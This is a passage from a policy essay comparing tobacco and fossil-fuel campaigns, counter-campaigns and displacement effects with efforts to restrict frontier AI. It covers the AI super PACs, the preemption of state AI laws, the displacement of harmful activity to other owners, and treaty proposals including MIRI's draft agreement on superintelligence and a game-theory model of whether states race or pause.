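The comptroller called the cost studies "erroneous and fundamentally flawed" because many things affect the price of a bond. That is a weak reply to a study that compares borrowers facing the same market. Isaac and Ginn (2024), in *Texas Anti-ESG Laws Are Working*, make a better criticism of a different study, from a foundation linked to the Texas Association of Business. They say it used official figures that the state later corrected, and that costs did not rise significantly on the corrected ones. (The association's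 own members include ExxonMobil and Chevron, so the protected industry may not have been united behind the laws.)

Even a cost of $500 million is about a twentieth of what Texas collects in oil and gas production tax in a year, so a legislator could know the exact cost and still vote for the law.

### Why banks and asset managers left the climate alliances

From about 2021, hundreds of banks, insurers and asset managers joined alliances whose members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Republican officials argued that competitors who agree among themselves to do less business with an industry may be breaking antitrust law.

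In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states alleged that the three had used their large shareholdings in coal producers to reduce coal output, and that this had raised the price of coal. The asset managers deny the allegations. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

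Legal risk best explains the insurers' withdrawal. Munich Re left the insurance alliance in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. Many others left after 23 Republican attorneys general sent the members a letter that May, and the alliance closed in 2024.

Politics explains more of what the American banks did. The six largest left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, after Donald Trump won the election and before he took office. No new law or court ruling prompted their departures. BlackRock left the asset managers' alliance in the same weeks and mentioned legal inquiries from public officials. Texas took BlackRock off its blacklist in June 2025. *Comptroller Glenn Hegar's Statement Following Today's Update to List of Financial Companies* (Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, 2025) calls this a "meaningful victory".

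Profit doesn't explain well why the banks left when they did, since they had stayed two years earlier, when oil companies made record profits. The banks probably put up so little resistance because membership earned them almost nothing. HSBC, Barclays and UBS also left in the summer of 2025, although Republican states had less power over them, and the banking alliance closed that October.

How much the campaign lost is less clear. The American banks belonged to the alliances for nearly all of 2024, yet campaign groups that track 65 large banks counted $869 billion of fossil-fuel financing that year, $162 billion more than in 2023. The alliances evidently did little to restrain lending. The policies that hurt coal companies were the banks' own, and a bank can keep its coal policy after leaving an alliance.

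### Smokers' groups and treaty suits

Tobacco companies tried to get more sympathetic people to speak for their unpopular industry. R.J. Reynolds organized smokers' rights groups in the late 1980s, and in 1993 Philip Morris helped create the National Smokers Alliance, which claimed about three million members. The alliance fought California's 1998 ban on smoking in bars, but the ban survived and the alliance disappeared soon afterward.

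The companies then tried investment treaties, which let a foreign investor take a government to an international tribunal instead of a national court. Jarman (2019) examined two cases in which tobacco companies had already lost in the country's high court. Australia had required plain packs without logos. After the government announced the plan, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company and sued under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim because it considered the restructuring an abuse. Uruguay had required warnings on 80 percent of the pack and allowed only one version of each brand. Philip Morris sued under a treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland, lost in July 2016 and had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

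Jarman argues that denormalization does not work on investment tribunals. Campaigners had spent years persuading governments to treat tobacco as a special case, but investment law promises every investor "fair and equitable treatment". Governments had to defend their rules as good public health policy, and the tobacco treaty helped them do so. The suits failed, but New Zealand held back its own plain packaging law while the Australian case was pending.

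### AI companies on both sides of an election

Leading the Future is a US super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. It wants light federal regulation of AI, and it raised $125 million with its affiliates in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Its main donors included Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

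Candidates backed by Leading the Future won all three of the congressional primaries it entered on the first night in March, two in Texas and one in North Carolina. In June it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. One of the advertisements against him attacked his past work for Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. The industry may have chosen a subject other than AI because it was not confident that voters agreed with it about AI.

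The campaign that defeated Bores drew such strong objections from OpenAI's employees that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. This is better evidence than Geoffrey Miller had in 2023 for his claim that AI companies are vulnerable through their staff.

In the November elections, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison is not very informative, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept in which only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. When the industry's allies took risks, they often lost. They put more than $4 million into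 Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, and a Democrat beat her.

Bores said afterwards that allying with "the worst parts of the AI industry" is "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Voters were uneasy about AI and data centers, but Democrats won almost everywhere that night and took both houses of Congress, so Graham might have lost even without AI money.

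The industry's split has a precedent in tobacco. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes, while its competitors complained that limits on marketing would protect Marlboro's lead. Anthropic may gain in the same way from rules it already follows, or it may simply believe in them. Whatever Anthropic's motive, both networks promote AI, so a campaigner who wants to stop the training of more powerful models cannot count on either network.

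### Overriding state laws

AI companies also want Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws. The tobacco industry similarly pushed states to override local smoking laws. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that this had been the industry's first priority because it could not beat local campaigners town by town.

The AI industry has had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".

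A lawsuit can pressure a legislature into changing a state law that an executive order cannot repeal. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, the state replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives the history.

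The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Two weeks after the election, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making it a minimum standard so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that any bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Strict federal rules are therefore easy to block, but a deadlock would also leave the state laws in place.

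### Subpoenas and damages against critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was funding them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages about SB 53, California's AI safety bill. It was fair to ask whether Musk was funding the critics, but messages to legislators about a bill have little to do with that.

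Fossil-fuel companies have gone further by suing campaign groups. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay the pipeline company Energy Transfer more than $660 million over protests at Standing Rock. A judge later cut the sum by about half, but even that amount would ruin most campaign groups.

### What a counterattack proves

Defenders of tobacco denormalization treated the industry's anger as proof that they were winning. That inference is very weak for AI because so much money is at stake. Suppose a limit on training would cost investors $1 trillion. Leading the Future's $125 million budget would then be worth spending if it lowered the chance of such a law by one in 8,000. The size of the budget is therefore consistent with a campaign for limits that is close to winning or one that has almost no chance.

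A counter-campaign is better judged by whether it reverses what the original campaign changed. If coal companies whose banks left the climate alliances can borrow as cheaply as they did before the campaign, the anti-ESG movement defeated that part of the climate campaign. If they can't, the movement mostly made bankers talk less about climate. Smoking bans and plain packaging survived the tobacco companies' efforts to stop them, so by this test the companies only delayed them.

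For AI, the test will be how members of Congress vote on whether the FRONTIER Act should be a floor or a ceiling. Leading the Future chose many candidates who already agreed with it, so their votes for a ceiling would not show that its spending had influenced them. Stronger evidence would be legislators changing their position after the network supported them or threatened to oppose them. In the clearest case so far, Byron Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation, contrary to the network's position, after it had spent over $2 million to help elect him governor of Florida.

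## Displacement to less scrupulous owners and markets

A company under attack does not have to fight back with lawsuits or election money. It can sell the business that people object to, and a buyer who minds the criticism less can carry on with it. This is displacement, and it can take four forms:

- The activity moves to other owners, as when a listed oil company sells a field to a private one.
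- It moves to other countries, as when cigarette companies lose smokers in America and look for new ones in Asia.
- It moves to other customers. In 2022 Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, agreed to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private American businesses, but it kept its police customers.
- Staff who mind the stigma leave, and people who don't mind it take their jobs.

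How much of a campaign's gain survives depends on how much of the activity moves and how harmful it is afterwards:

net reduction in harm = reduction at the target × (1 − share that moves × relative harm)

Relative harm is the harm per unit of activity after the move divided by the harm per unit before it. Displacement increases total harm only if the share of activity that moves, multiplied by the relative harm, is more than one. Suppose an oil company gives up 100 barrels a day. If others pump 60 of them with the same pollution per barrel, 40 percent of the campaign's gain remains, and if they pump all 100, none does. When all 100 barrels move, total harm rises if the new owners pollute any more per barrel than the old one. When only 60 move, the new owners would have to pollute more than 1.67 times as much per barrel for total harm to rise.

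### Oil fields with new owners

*Transferred Emissions*, by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, examined about 3,000 sales of oil and gas assets between 2017 and 2021. Listed companies sold to private ones in 886 deals, compared with 541 in the other direction. Deals in which the seller had a climate commitment that the buyer lacked rose from about 10 percent of the total in 2018 to 15 percent in 2021. State-owned companies such as Indonesia's Pertamina and China's CNOOC were among the top buyers, according to *Oil giants sell dirty wells to buyers with looser climate goals* (The Financial Express, 2022).

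These counts show where the fields went, but not what the new owners did with them. They also don't show that stigma caused the sales, since oil companies often sell fields to pay off debt or buy back shares.

Malek and colleagues also describe cases that they chose to show what can go wrong, and that they say are not representative. In 2021 Apache sold about 2,100 Texas wells to Slant Operating, a small company. Of these, 859 were inactive, and inactive wells can leak methane until they are plugged. At its usual pace, Slant would need more than 120 years to plug them all. In Nigeria, Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold a field to a private company, and flaring there (burning off unwanted gas) quadrupled.

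A broader study of African oil is more reassuring. Chang, Christensen and McKinley used satellites to measure flaring at sites run by companies that had promised to end routine flaring. Chicago Booth Review's *Oil Companies Are Often Accused of Greenwashing. Not This Time* (2025) reports that flaring fell by 41 percent at the sites these companies kept and rose by nearly 167 percent at those they sold to companies that had made no such promise. They sold only 6 percent of their holdings to such buyers, so if every site initially flared equally, total flaring fell by about 28 percent. The abstract of *Filling the Governance Gap*, another version of the study, gives a 35 percent fall and a 70 percent rise, which imply about the same total reduction. On these figures, the companies would have had to sell between a fifth and a third of their sites to such buyers to cancel the reduction.

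The researchers cannot prove that the promise caused the fall. They suspect that companies sold so little because few buyers would pay an acceptable price, which made cleaning up the cheaper option.

### Polluting plants and dearer capital

The most careful evidence on changes of ownership comes from American factories. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales, made between 2000 and 2020, of plants that released toxic chemicals. They found no difference between the change in pollution at these plants and the change at unsold plants. The sellers' and buyers' other plants did not become cleaner either.

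Public pressure seems to have prompted many of the sales. After an environmental incident became public, a company was almost twice as likely as average to sell a polluting plant. The buyers were more likely to be private and less likely to have an ESG rating. Many already did business with the seller, so the seller could keep using what the plant made. Duchin and colleagues found that after the sales, the sellers' ESG ratings improved and regulators took action against them less often.

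In terms of the formula, all of the activity moved to new owners and the relative harm was about one. The sales cancelled the gain that campaigners might have hoped for but did not increase pollution, so less scrutinized owners evidently do not always pollute more.

Pressure can also backfire when nothing changes hands. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that a polluting company becomes dirtier when it has to pay more for capital. Clean equipment costs money now and pays off later, and expensive capital makes later profits less attractive. They use a standard formula for the value of an investment:

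value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose a dirty project pays 100 a year forever, while a clean one pays 50 next year and 4 percent more each year after that. At a discount rate of 8 percent, both are worth 1,250. At 9 percent, the dirty project is worth 1,111 and the clean one only 1,000, so an undecided company will choose the dirty one.

Hartzmark and Shue tested the idea on company data from 2002 to 2020. When the share price of a company in the most polluting fifth rose by 10 percent, which makes capital cheaper, its emissions over the next year fell by about 8 tons per million dollars of revenue. That is more than the average company in the cleanest fifth emits in total, about 5 tons. But the most polluting companies emit about 1,300 tons per million dollars, 261 times as much as the cleanest, so the drop is well under 1 percent of their emissions.

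The study also measures emissions per dollar of revenue, and acknowledges that a company's total emissions will fall if capital becomes expensive enough to shrink the company. Since divestment has barely raised the cost of capital for most companies, it has probably done little harm of this kind. The mechanism could still matter for AI, because a developer short of money might cut its safety research before it cut work on next year's product.

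### Cigarettes in poorer countries

American cigarette exports roughly quadrupled between 1985 and 1996, while Americans smoked less. The US government helped by threatening trade sanctions against Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand unless they opened their markets. The economists Frank Chaloupka and Adit Laixuthai estimated in 1996 that, by 1991, opening these four markets had raised cigarette consumption per person there by nearly 10 percent.

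Stigma probably did not cause much of this expansion. Philip Morris would have wanted Asian customers even if Americans had admired the company, and it could sell cigarettes in Seoul while still selling them in Chicago. The often-cited fact that about four-fifths of the world's tobacco users live in low- and middle-income countries is weak evidence of displacement, because more than four-fifths of the world's people live there too.

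The World Health Organization estimates that the number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, although the world's population grew by about a third. This suggests that the industry did not replace all the customers it lost. In the organization's South-East Asia region, the share of men who use tobacco fell from 70 percent to 37 percent. The number of users is still rising in Africa, mainly because the population is growing fast. Both cigarettes and restrictions spread to poorer countries, the restrictions partly through the tobacco treaty, and the restrictions seem to have had the larger effect.

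### Coal plants that closed

Coal is the clearest case in which displacement did not cancel the gain from restricting finance. Green and Vallee found that plants whose owners had relied on banks with strict coal policies were more likely to close, and that those that stayed open emitted less, probably because they ran less. A closed plant cannot pass to a worse owner, although other coal plants may replace some of its electricity. Green and Vallee also cite research finding that private, institutional and foreign investors owned only 11 percent of American coal power capacity, which suggests that few plants had passed to such owners.

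Coal probably differs from oil fields and factories because the banks restricted loans, which every owner needed. A listed company that sells a factory to escape its shareholders' disapproval can look for a buyer with no such shareholders. But anyone who bought a coal plant would usually need a loan too, and most of the industry's traditional lenders were withdrawing. Campaigners have also tried to prevent sales directly. *How to Exit Coal* (Louvel, Mazounie et al., 2021) demands that companies close their coal facilities rather than sell them.

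### Cautious developers leaving first

For AI, the main worry, raised earlier, is that stigma drives out the most cautious researchers first. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of them very worried about safety. If stigma drives out half of the worried ones and a tenth of the others, 18 people leave, and the worried share of the staff falls from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

Whether the departure of worried researchers makes AI more dangerous depends on what they did at the company. If they mostly made the models more capable, their departure slows the company down. If they were the ones who could persuade managers to delay a risky release, losing them could do more harm than the slowdown does good.

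Employees who leave an AI company may also build the same technology elsewhere. A group of OpenAI employees left in late 2020, partly because they disagreed with the company about safety, and founded Anthropic. Anthropic now trains some of the most powerful models in the world, so their departure added a competitor in frontier AI.

Work also moves between companies. Employee protests led Google not to renew its military contract to analyse drone footage, and Palantir took over much of the work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million to expand the system. The protests kept Google out of the project for a while but did not stop the military from getting the software.

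Anthropic has justified continuing to develop AI with the familiar displacement argument that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same thing. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The displacement argument requires that a careful company's rivals take over most of its work and that they be clearly more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, which opposes the race to superintelligence, graded eight developers' safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. These grades support the view that some developers are worse than others. But none of the eight got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.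 If the careful companies are hardly better prepared for the worst outcome, driving them out would reduce safety less than they claim.

### Chips, sites and staff

Opponents of frontier AI can reply that its development is much harder to transfer to a new owner than an oil field. A private company can buy a field and keep pumping with the same equipment. A new frontier developer would need a huge number of advanced chips, nearly all of them made by one company, TSMC. It would also need some of the few researchers who have trained frontier models. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

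These needs make a secret project difficult, though perhaps not for a government. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. But biological laboratories are fairly easy to disguise, whereas satellites can see a site that uses as much power as a city.

The reply is much weaker against displacement to an existing rival. If OpenAI stopped training, the companies that rent chips to it could offer them to Google, Meta or xAI, which already have the staff to use them. A shortage of chips makes this more likely, because rivals are waiting for more. Scarcity prevents displacement only if somebody restricts the total supply or what anyone may do with it, as the banks did with money for coal. Campaigners could borrow a demand from the coal movement and ask a developer that quits not to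 hand over its chips or sell its model weights. But a developer that rents its chips could hardly stop the cloud company from renting them to someone else.

### How far behind the followers are

Displacement to China would take longer, and the gap between Chinese and American models gives a rough idea of how much longer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index in late September 2026. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, came from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which reported a score of 46.3. SiliconANGLE reported scores of 45 and 44 for the next two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which are also Chinese.

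Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Seven months is a meaningful lead. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, and at that rate a model seven months behind can manage tasks only about 30 percent as long. The true gap may be wider than test scores show, since developers can prepare a model for well-known tests.

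If American developers stopped and Chinese ones kept up their pace, the Chinese would draw level within about a year. That is far too little time for a campaign to rely on, although it might be enough to negotiate. A campaign that only slowed American companies would leave much more time. If it slowed them by a fifth, a seven-month gap would shrink by a fifth of a month each month and take almost three years to close.

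Both calculations assume that the followers' progress does not depend on the leaders, which is probably wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Chinese companies also learn from American research and from seeing which products work. If the leaders stopped, the followers would soon have nothing to copy and would have to run their own failed experiments, with fewer advanced chips.

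## The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI

If followers can take over whatever the leaders give up, opponents of an industry need an agreement that binds both. Climate campaigners have been working on one for fossil fuels. In 2020 the political scientist Peter Newell and the writer Andrew Simms proposed a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the nuclear treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, countries with them promised to pursue disarmament, and all kept access to civilian nuclear power. The version for coal, oil and gas has three matching parts:

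- Governments would approve no new exploration or extraction.
- They would wind down existing mines and wells on an agreed schedule.
- Richer countries would help poorer ones pay for clean energy and replace the income they lose.

This is a supply-side policy, because it limits how much fuel companies produce instead of how much people burn.

### Thirty countries and 1 percent of production

The Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign says in *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* that 30 countries are now developing the treaty. In 2024 there were 14: Colombia, Timor-Leste, Antigua and Barbuda, and 11 Pacific island states (Fiji, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Niue, Palau, Samoa, the Solomon Islands, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu). The Bahamas, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Cambodia had joined by the end of 2025. A Turkish news report, *Antalya'daki COP31'de Fosil Yakıt Anlaşması'na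 imza atan ülke sayısı 30'a yükseldi*, lists Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guatemala, Panama, Nepal, Kenya and Ghana among the latest to join.

There is no treaty to sign yet, although the Turkish report says that these countries have signed it. Members take part in discussions, and Pakistan joined the discussions to "understand the contours" of the proposal (Fossil Fuel Treaty, 2024). The 24 countries named above produce roughly 1 percent of the world's fossil fuels, and Colombia produces more than half of that.

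A larger group met in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026 for the first conference on moving away from fossil fuels, to which Colombia and the Netherlands had invited 57 countries. *Summary of the High-Level Segment of the First Conference* (Allan and Jones, 2026) reports that the participants accounted for a third of the world's fossil-fuel consumption and a fifth of its production. Norway, Canada, Australia and Nigeria attended. *Transitioning away from fossil fuels conference concludes with 5 key deliverables* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) does not list the United States, China, Russia, India or Saudi Arabia among the participants.

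The conference set up a scientific panel and three working groups, on national roadmaps, finance and trade. It also scheduled a second conference, which Tuvalu and Ireland will host in July 2027. It did not produce a treaty or agree to negotiate one. Ghana, Panama, Malawi and Vanuatu wanted a binding agreement, but another country objected that a treaty would drive away many producers. Nigeria would accept only a "phase-down" of fossil fuels.

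Abelardo de la Espriella became Colombia's president in August, promising to revive oil and gas exploration, and his government then withdrew from the Santa Marta group, according to Grattan's Associated Press article *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia*. It is unclear whether Colombia has also left the bloc developing the treaty. If it has, the bloc has lost most of its fossil fuel production.

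By November, 23 countries had announced voluntary roadmaps or plans to write them. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj told Grattan that the global roadmap Brazil had drawn up was more of a "transitioning mood board" than a map.

The UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, ended on November 22 without an overall agreement. According to Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026), the European Union and others had rejected a draft that left out fossil fuels. The treaty campaign took the deadlock as proof that willing countries should negotiate separately. Those countries could move faster without the ones that would veto a treaty, but the treaty would not cover the excluded countries' oil.

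### Why campaigners chose supply

The political theorist Fergus Green argued in 2018 that campaigners should promote "anti-fossil-fuel norms", simple moral rules against particular activities such as opening a coal mine. Greenhouse gases come from billions of exhaust pipes and boilers, but a mine has an owner and a government that licensed it, so people know whom to blame. A satellite can photograph a new mine, whereas a country's emissions total depends on estimates and sometimes on credits for forests elsewhere. Anyone can also tell whether a government has kept a promise to allow no new coal mines, while a government that promises net zero by 2050 may face no embarrassment for falling short until that year.

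The campaign adds that rules covering only emissions let governments pose as climate leaders while approving new oil fields. This fairly describes Norway, where nearly all new cars are electric and the state earns a great deal from oil and gas exports.

Simple rules can also be crude. Colombia's previous government stopped awarding exploration contracts for both oil and gas. The country's new environment minister says the resulting gas shortages forced some factories to burn dirtier fuels. His government wants more drilling, so he has a motive to say this, but he could well be right, because coal releases roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as gas for the same energy.

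### How much other producers replace

The main weakness of limiting supply is that when one country withholds oil, the price rises and other producers pump more. How much more depends on elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price rises by 1 percent. If a 1 percent rise in price makes people buy 0.2 percent less oil, the elasticity of demand (*Ed*) is −0.2. If the same rise makes producers pump 0.6 percent more, the elasticity of supply (*Es*) is 0.6.

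Suppose a group of countries withholds 1 percent of the world's oil. The price has to rise until lower consumption and extra production elsewhere together make up the missing 1 percent. Each 1 percent on the price closes 0.8 percent of the gap (0.2 from buyers and 0.6 from producers), so the price rises by 1.25 percent. Consumption falls by 0.25 percent, and other producers pump 0.75 percent more. In general:

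fall in consumption per unit withheld = *Ed* ÷ (*Ed* − *Es*) = −0.2 ÷ (−0.2 − 0.6) = 0.25

Producers outside the group therefore extract three more barrels for every four that the group leaves in the ground. They also earn about 2 percent more, since they sell more oil at a higher price. If the countries developing the treaty stopped all their oil production now, world oil consumption would fall by about a quarter of 1 percent.

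These elasticities are illustrative and change over time. As electric cars get cheaper, drivers can respond more to high petrol prices, so withholding a barrel of oil reduces consumption by more. With a demand elasticity of −0.6, each barrel withheld would reduce consumption by half a barrel.

Countries can also avoid the problem by cutting supply and demand together. If importers give up one barrel for every barrel that exporters withhold, the price does not change, and nobody else has a reason to pump or burn more. Some participants at Santa Marta proposed clubs of buyers and sellers, which could do this. Such clubs are a better idea than a supply treaty alone, although they need large importers to join.

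### MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence

The closest equivalent for AI is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Nate Soares runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) is written for a coalition led by the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, as the counterpart to a ban on new oil fields. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. It is also less computing than went into some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. They chose a low limit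 because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep making small runs more productive.

The second part of the fossil-fuel treaty, winding down existing production, fits AI less well. MIRI's proposal would let people keep using current models and would instead wind down unsupervised computing power. Governments would find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities. Sixteen such chips running at half speed would need roughly two to four years to reach the banned level, depending on the precision of the calculations, so a secret project would have to use many hidden sites or wait years.

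The third part is help for countries that join. A country that stops drilling loses income, and participants at Santa Marta said that credit rating agencies had downgraded governments for announcing plans to phase down production. Most countries have no frontier AI company to lose. MIRI's draft would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would impose sanctions on those that still refused to join. The United States would give up the most, and the draft acknowledges that the country would surrender its technological lead.

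MIRI also wants to restrict research, which has no parallel in the fossil-fuel proposal. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a hundredth of the computing power, a limit on computing power would soon prevent very little. But inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can check what researchers are working on. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research, and it could forbid a lot of harmless work. The research restriction is probably the draft's weakest part, but it cannot be dropped because the limit on training depends on it.

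### When a pause serves both countries

Critics reply that neither the United States nor China would sign, because each would gain by continuing while the other stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simple game. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause, without knowing the other's choice. The state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose *C*, measured relative to the value of winning.

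Take two evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing. (The figures here use the paper's formulas and its setting for low uncertainty about the technology.) If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, so racing is worth:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*)

This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. So if a state thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, it does better by pausing, as long as its rival pauses too.

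If the rival races, pausing is much less attractive. It lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12 percent, because the rival will probably win anyway, and it cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50 percent to 18 percent. Pausing alone makes sense only if *C* is above about 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, there are two stable outcomes, one where both states pause and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. Inspections of the kind MIRI proposes would be most useful in this range.

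The model is useful mainly for showing that the critics' claim depends on numbers. It doesn't show that the real numbers favour a pause, and two of its assumptions make a pause look easier than it is.

In the model, somebody still wins when both states pause, so the "moratorium" is really a slower race with no risk. If instead neither state got superintelligence, and each thought this no better than losing, racing against a state that had stopped would be worth 0.85 − 0.15 × *C*, which is positive until *C* reaches about 5.7.

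The other is the 15 percent risk. A government that put the risk at 1 percent, but still expected racing to raise its chance of winning to 82 percent, would pause alongside its rival only if *C* were above about 38. Someone who counts human extinction as a loss thousands of times greater than any victory would pause even at a 1 percent risk, but governments rarely reason like this about small probabilities.

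Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, and includes an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence.

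### Barrels and model weights

Dozens of countries produce oil, while companies in the United States and China train nearly all the most powerful AI models. A treaty between those two countries would cover most of the supply, leaving few other producers to fill the gap at first. But Scher and colleagues expect that the next country would catch up within a couple of years if only those two signed.

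Each barrel of oil must be extracted and can be burned only once, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them almost for free. The elasticity formula assumes that lost production becomes increasingly expensive to replace, which stops being true once a powerful model has leaked. An AI treaty therefore has to prevent the first copy, whereas an oil treaty can still do some good after any number of violations.

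A single violation of an AI treaty could also do far more harm than a violation of a fossil fuel treaty. Climate damage depends on the total that everyone burns, so a country that cheats adds damage in proportion to what it burns. A single superintelligence project might be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If five of them stop, it falls to 41 percent. That reduction is well worth having, but it removes less than half the danger. It is smaller still if the other five hire the researchers and rent the chips of those that stopped.

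This is why MIRI demands a halt in every country and is prepared to disrupt projects outside the agreement, whereas the fossil-fuel campaign can start with a small country like Vanuatu.

### Rules made without the main producers

The fossil-fuel campaign cites treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons as proof that its approach can work. The 1997 landmine treaty is the better example. Canada and other willing governments negotiated it outside the UN's consensus talks, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. The number of countries making landmines still fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and the United States largely stopped using them. But the treaty had the least effect where mines seemed most useful. Russia has laid them across Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian invasion.

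The nuclear record is less encouraging, since a 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons but no country that has them has joined. The 1968 treaty that Newell and Simms took as their model did much more to limit the spread of the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union backed it from the start. Both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft also relies on the backing of the two leading powers from the start, though it asks them to accept the same limit as everyone else.

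A group of countries without frontier developers could probably make the pursuit of superintelligence look less respectable. It could refuse to host large training runs and give American or Chinese politicians a rule to cite. The Powering Past Coal Alliance also began with countries that had little to lose, and some large coal users joined later. However, coal was getting easier to give up in those years, whereas AI gets more tempting with each new model.

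Such a group would have more power if it included the countries that make the hardware. The Netherlands, which co-hosted the Santa Marta conference, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. These countries could slow frontier AI even if they trained no models themselves. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019. Restricting sales that supply American developers would instead mean defying the United States, which Taiwan and South Korea depend on for their defence.
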